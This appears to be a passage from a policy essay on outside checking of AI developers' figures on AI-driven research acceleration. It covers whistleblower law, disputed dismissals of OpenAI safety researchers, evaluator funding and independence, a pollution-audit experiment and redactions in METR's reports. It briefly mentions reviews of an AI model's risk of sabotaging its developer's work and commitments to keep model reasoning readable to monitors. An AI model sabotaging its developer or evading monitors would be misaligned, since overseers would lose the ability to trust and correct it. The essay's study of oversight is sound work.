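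The calculation leaves out damage to reputation, which may be a listed company's largest loss, and treats the company as one person. An executive doesn't personally receive the $81 million, and a prison term is just as bad for her whether the company earns $1 billion or $100 billion. This is the main argument for personal signatures in an industry whose revenues have outgrown the fines.

### Why detection depends on insiders

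The 10% chance of detection is an assumption, and the real chance depends largely on insiders. An evaluator can re-rate tasks and match logs, but an instruction to "be generous this month" may exist only in a conversation. Suppose five people know the developer manipulated its figure, and each independently has a 2% chance of telling someone who can act. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. If protection raised each person's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one tells would be about 41%.

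Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, that employee reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or being given significantly different duties. In later work, the same economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light.

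Staff at an AI developer have further reasons to keep quiet about a false figure. Many hold shares that would lose value if it were exposed, and few outsiders could understand what they know.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or breaches of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the matter |
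| EU whistleblower directive, for the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors and former staff | Breaches of the Act | The company's own channel or public authorities; the public in limited cases |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from 2025 | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, or substantial and specific dangers to the public | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress or a supervisor |
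| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Staff of listed companies | Suspected fraud on shareholders | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor |

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and to tell each person who makes a report, every month, what they have done about it. But an engineer who maintains an automation index may not count as someone who manages safety risk, and so may not be covered by the act's protections for insiders. If not, she would have to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report a suspected breach of law to the government. That law would help her only if she suspected that the false figure broke a law.

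None of these laws lists outside evaluators among the people staff may safely report to. Researchers at AI developers sign confidentiality agreements that cover nearly everything an evaluator of automation figures needs, including unreleased models, compute and internal surveys. The SEC forbids companies from using such agreements to stop anyone from contacting the SEC, but no equivalent rule protects contact with METR. A company could fire and sue a researcher who tells METR without permission that the company's ratings are inflated.

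A developer can remove most of the problem by permitting its staff to share information with outside evaluators, as Anthropic has done for METR's embedded researchers, but it can withdraw this voluntary permission. Lawmakers could add accredited evaluators to the lists of protected recipients and require them to keep what they hear confidential.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows how unclear these limits can be. On 1 October 2026 the company said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three who left, all worked on safety or alignment.

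Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research while their staff spent six days in its offices studying the attack on Hugging Face. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* says that the Wall Street Journal's report of the dismissals did not link them to that work. However, CNBC (2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni both believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators.

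The three gave their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They write that the company was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

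Wang says OpenAI told her it had fired her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it, and her phone combined the two inboxes. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI rejected this account on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes its statement that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company denied firing the researchers for raising safety concerns and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors. It signed those contracts the following month.

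Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled or who received it. The company says it generally keeps employment matters private. The two sides disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI could help settle that by publishing the rules on contact with evaluators that applied in August, which would reveal nothing about its models.

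The dismissals may make staff more cautious with evaluators, whatever the reason for them. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes a post in which Wang told staff that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Both have an interest in this account, but an evaluator who interviews OpenAI's staff now has to consider that some of them may share these fears.

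Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, but its reply of 9 October contained no such rules. An evaluator can ask for these rules in her contract before she starts. The rules should list the subjects any employee may discuss with her without a manager's approval, and name someone to settle unclear cases within a day. They should bar the developer from trying to find out who spoke to her, except under a court order. They should also require the developer to tell her whenever it disciplines or dismisses someone she has interviewed, so that she can report how many such cases there were.

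## Who does the checking, who pays, and what may be published

An evaluator can insist on such contract terms only if she can afford to lose the work, which depends on who employs and funds her. Nonprofits, commercial testing firms, accounting firms and public institutes could all check developers' automation figures, but none currently combines the necessary skill, size and independence.

### The candidates

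Nonprofits have done most of the outside checking so far. According to CNBC, METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Researchers at METR and Apollo Research know from experience how a test of a model can go wrong, but there are far too few of them to examine every large developer each year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff on METR's November assessment at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours. By comparison, the $25 million that Enron paid for its 2000 audit would have bought 50,000 hours even at $500 an hour.

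Commercial firms can grow faster because they can sell shares and services. Vals AI, which builds tests of models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. But developers are obvious customers for such firms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence also depends on whether an auditor has to ask, after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

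Accounting firms employ thousands of people who know how to sample records and test controls. They would have to hire machine learning specialists to judge whether Claude or a researcher led an experiment, much as they hire actuaries to check pension estimates. Some firms also have business ties to developers. Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would give Claude to its 470,000 staff, and PwC became a reseller of ChatGPT's business version in 2024. An accountant who gives an opinion under ISAE 3000 must be independent of the client, so these ties could disqualify a firm.

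Taxpayers fund public institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute, so a developer can't cut their income. The UK institute has skilled staff and tests unreleased models, but only when developers agree. According to METR's *Featured Research*, the nonprofit partners with the institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so public bodies can get some of the skills they lack from outside. Politics is a bigger problem. In 2025 the British and American governments both removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names and changed their priorities.

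| Candidate | Judging AI research | Testing records | Size | Main pressure on its judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits | Strong | Still learning | Tens of people | Losing access to developers |
| Commercial testing firms | Strong in their own field | Varies | Tens of people, or a large parent company | Losing customers |
| Accounting firms | Weak without outside specialists | Strong | Thousands of people | Losing other business with the developer |
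| Public institutes | Strong in a few countries | Limited | Hundreds of people at most | A change of government policy |

### METR's rule against payment

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and is funded by donations. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. METR does accept free tokens, the units developers use to measure model use. Anthropic supplied tokens for the November assessment, and METR used most of them for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny.

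Free tokens create a smaller conflict of interest than a fee because METR can't pay salaries with them. They still save METR money, and it could publish what the tokens would have cost at list price so readers can judge how much. If METR used Claude to analyse evidence about Claude, it should also repeat part of the analysis with another company's model.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's rule on donations, as The Straits Times describes it, covers companies and executives but not ordinary employees or investors. Anthropic's share sale in November made many of those employees and investors richer, and some may want to give money to AI safety groups. METR could answer part of the criticism by stating whether it accepts such gifts and naming large donors who own shares in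 a developer.

An unpaid evaluator still depends on the developer for access. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", The Indian Express reports. METR and Redwood Research, which had no fee at stake, have described this effect in their own work. When they investigated the attack on Hugging Face for OpenAI in August, they planned to spend two days at the company but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings. But they also said that they did not want to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this concern had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the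 report.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) lists the tasks as attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing whether they behave as intended and testing their safeguards. The tasks do not include checking automation figures, but the appointment set an example for how a developer picks and pays an evaluator. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's part directly.

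Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture has the largest Claude Code deployment of any Anthropic customer. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025.

On the day of the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. They want evaluators that are not owned or governed by any frontier AI company, have no other significant business with such companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business.

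Anthropic says that the work is urgent, that no settled system for funding it exists yet, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the arrangement is not exclusive, so Anthropic will use other evaluators and Accenture will work for other developers. The urgency and the lack of a funding system explain why Anthropic pays the evaluator itself, but not why it chose Accenture, a large customer and business partner. Anthropic could have paid a firm without those ties, though it might have struggled to find one of similar size.

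In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that, to be independent, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might pass the test of financial dependence, because even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. But Enron's fees of $52 million were also less than 1% of Arthur Andersen's revenue, and Andersen's partners still worried about losing them. The pressure falls on the managers whose own results depend on the client, so an evaluator should disclose how it pays the people who sign the report.

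### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pay for audits comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The state licensed the auditors and limited how many years in a row they could work for the same factory.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system over two years with the state's pollution regulator. The sample was 473 factories. A random draw put 233 of them into the new system, and the rest kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

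- a random draw decided which auditor went to which factory;
- the auditors' pay came from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly;
- independent technical staff measured a random 20% of the readings again, soon after the auditor's visit;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often reported values just below the limit. Under the new system, they were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems also made fewer false reports under the new one. Factories in the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. In 2015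 the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors.

Gujarat already had licences and a limit on repeat visits, and neither kept the auditors honest. American lawmakers favour licensing for AI verifiers, which could fail in the same way. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposes that governments license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to test AI companies. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep developers' favour. The FRONTIER Act includes licensed verifiers, and in September California's governor signed one bill that creates a framework for IVOs and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. If developers can still choose and pay their licensed verifier, the new system will be much like Gujarat's old one.

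Central payment would be the easiest of the new system's four parts to copy. A public body could pay the evaluators with money collected from every large developer. A levy of 0.5% on AI spending would raise about $17 million a year from one developer at the FRONTIER Act's upper threshold, more than METR received in contributions in 2024.

Random assignment is harder because there are few qualified evaluators. If only three groups can judge AI research and one of them has business with the developer, the draw is between the other two. It would still stop the developer from rejecting a group that was strict the year before. Evaluators fear losing access as well as money, and a central pool alone would not solve that. The developer would also have to admit whichever evaluator was drawn.

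Repeat checks would work well for the automation index. A second team could re-rate 60 tasks chosen at random from the 300 an evaluator had reviewed. If the evaluator had wrongly approved one task in ten, the chance that the 60 included none of those errors would be 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. The results would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where an instrument could measure a chimney's emissions. If two teams disagree about whether Claude "led" a task, either the definition is vague or one team was lenient, and a regulator would need many cases to tell which.

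The experiment tested the four parts together, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Its setting also differs from METR's, because METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses. The findings are most relevant to arrangements like Accenture's, where the developer picks and pays the evaluator.

### The October talks over editorial control

An otherwise independent evaluator can still lose control of the text she publishes. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

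In October, The Indian Express carried a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had shifted by 8 October.

The companies worried that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having the developer's employees observe evaluators, and banning an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both would weaken a check of automation figures, because staff would speak less freely with a colleague watching, and an evaluator confined to one company could not compare how two developers rate the same kind of task.

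Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve full texts, that it routinely redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause could cover almost every figure in an audit of AI research, because nearly all the evidence is confidential.

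On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms for METR's embedded team the next day. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

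METR's published work in 2026 appeared under quite different terms:

| METR's work | What the developer could do to the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report (May) | Veto publication | Anthropic did not use the veto |
| Hugging Face investigation, with Redwood Research (August) | Redact non-public information and comment on drafts | OpenAI redacted some of it, and the evaluators changed structure, emphasis and tone after its comments |
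| Summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Review and edit, with METR approving the final text | METR published the summary |
| Assessment of acceleration and review of the August risk report (November) | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A veto is worse for readers than a right to redact, even though METR's May review lost no text. If Anthropic had vetoed that review, the public might never have learned that METR had written it. In November, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and whether its findings depended on what was missing. Deeper access produces more evidence that a developer will want to hide. The May review gave Anthropic less to remove, because its main subject was a small survey that the company had already summarised in public.

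### What readers lost in November

In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish called the November redactions a trade-off. He stood by Anthropic's reasons for them, which were commercial secrecy and not helping other developers go faster, but said the company was still assessing the pros and cons.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but in the part of its report that uncutnews reprints, it described in detail the problems the redactions caused. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Because the public can't judge this evidence, reconcile it with evidence from elsewhere or draw its own conclusions, METR wrote that people have to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal for a question this important. It included a table of the key evidence that marks what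 it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

Readers can test the published benchmark analysis, but it doesn't settle the question. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of 1.9x ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x under other reasonable choices of method. METR's confidence in a doubling therefore rests partly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Readers of METR's earlier Frontier Risk Report, which covered four developers, were in a better position because METR could say that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

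Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that society can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement. She thinks the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for auditors to "verify" companies' claims, and that companies do not yet make claims precise enough to verify. Her objection is weaker for counts, such as the share of code that Claude wrote, because an evaluator can apply a published definition. It applies fully to estimates of how much of the acceleration AI caused. From the same records, one competent evaluator could credit AI with 40% and another with 80%, and readers would want to see why.

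### The two versions of the August risk report

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much a public version can leave out. The company wrote a public version and a private one, which it shared with METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

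METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL quotes it. METR calculated 1.97x from figures in the private version and, according to Brinsa, suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The wording mattered because 2x is Anthropic's threshold. Someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably imagine 1.3x, well below the threshold, while a reader of the private version would know that Anthropic might already have crossed it. That difference is probably material under the test US financial auditors use, since it changes the total mix of information.

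An evaluator who reads both the public and private versions of a report can measure the gap between them. Before opening the private version, she reads the public one and writes down her estimate of the chance that the company has crossed its threshold. Suppose she writes 10%, then raises it to 40% after reading the private version. She can publish both numbers without revealing any secret, and the developer then has to explain why readers of the public version would underestimate the chance so much. Several evaluators should do this, because one person may have misread the public version.

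### Remedies

Anthropic's reasons for redacting are much stronger arguments against publishing the evidence than against showing it to a few people who are bound to keep it secret.

A regulator could receive the evaluator's full report while the public gets a summary. PulseAugur reports that METR has proposed options of this kind, in which developers share information with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. The regulator could also act on the report, for example by requiring stronger safeguards. But it would need staff who can judge the evidence, and an exemption from freedom of information laws. The public would depend on the regulator's judgement as well as the evaluator's. The recent history of the PCAOB shows how quickly politicians can weaken a regulator. METR also concedes that disclosure rules could lead developers to avoid looking for risks.

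A second evaluator could read the unredacted text of METR's November assessment, as METR has done for Anthropic's own reports. METR read both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It again worked from the unredacted text in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work (METR 2026). The second evaluator would read the evidence before METR's conclusions and write down her own estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share in it. If she arrived at 1.9x and 75%, readers would have good reason to trust METR's judgement, but 1.4x and 40% would show that the evidence allows very different answers.

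She would see only the evidence that Anthropic gave METR, so she could not discover what the company had withheld. She would also be one more person who could leak confidential information. Evaluators can reduce that risk with internal rules. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

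The easiest remedy is to list what readers can't check, and METR's table in the November assessment is a good start. It would be more useful if each entry also gave the effect of the missing evidence on the estimate, so that readers knew how much of the conclusion they were taking on trust. For example, an evaluator might write that the published evidence alone supports a best guess of 1.6x and that three redacted items raise it to 2x. California's SB 53 already has a related rule. Developers that redact the safety documents the law makes them publish must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

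Every evaluator should publish the list, because doing so costs almost nothing. The second reader is worth the risk of leaks when a conclusion depends heavily on redacted evidence, as it did in November. A full report to a regulator makes most sense when the figure triggers legal duties, because the regulator must then make a decision it may have to defend in court.

Redactions could also expire. A training method that gives Anthropic an advantage in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, when publishing it would do little harm. An evaluator's contract could require the developer to review each redaction after twelve months and either release the passage or explain to the evaluator why it is still sensitive.
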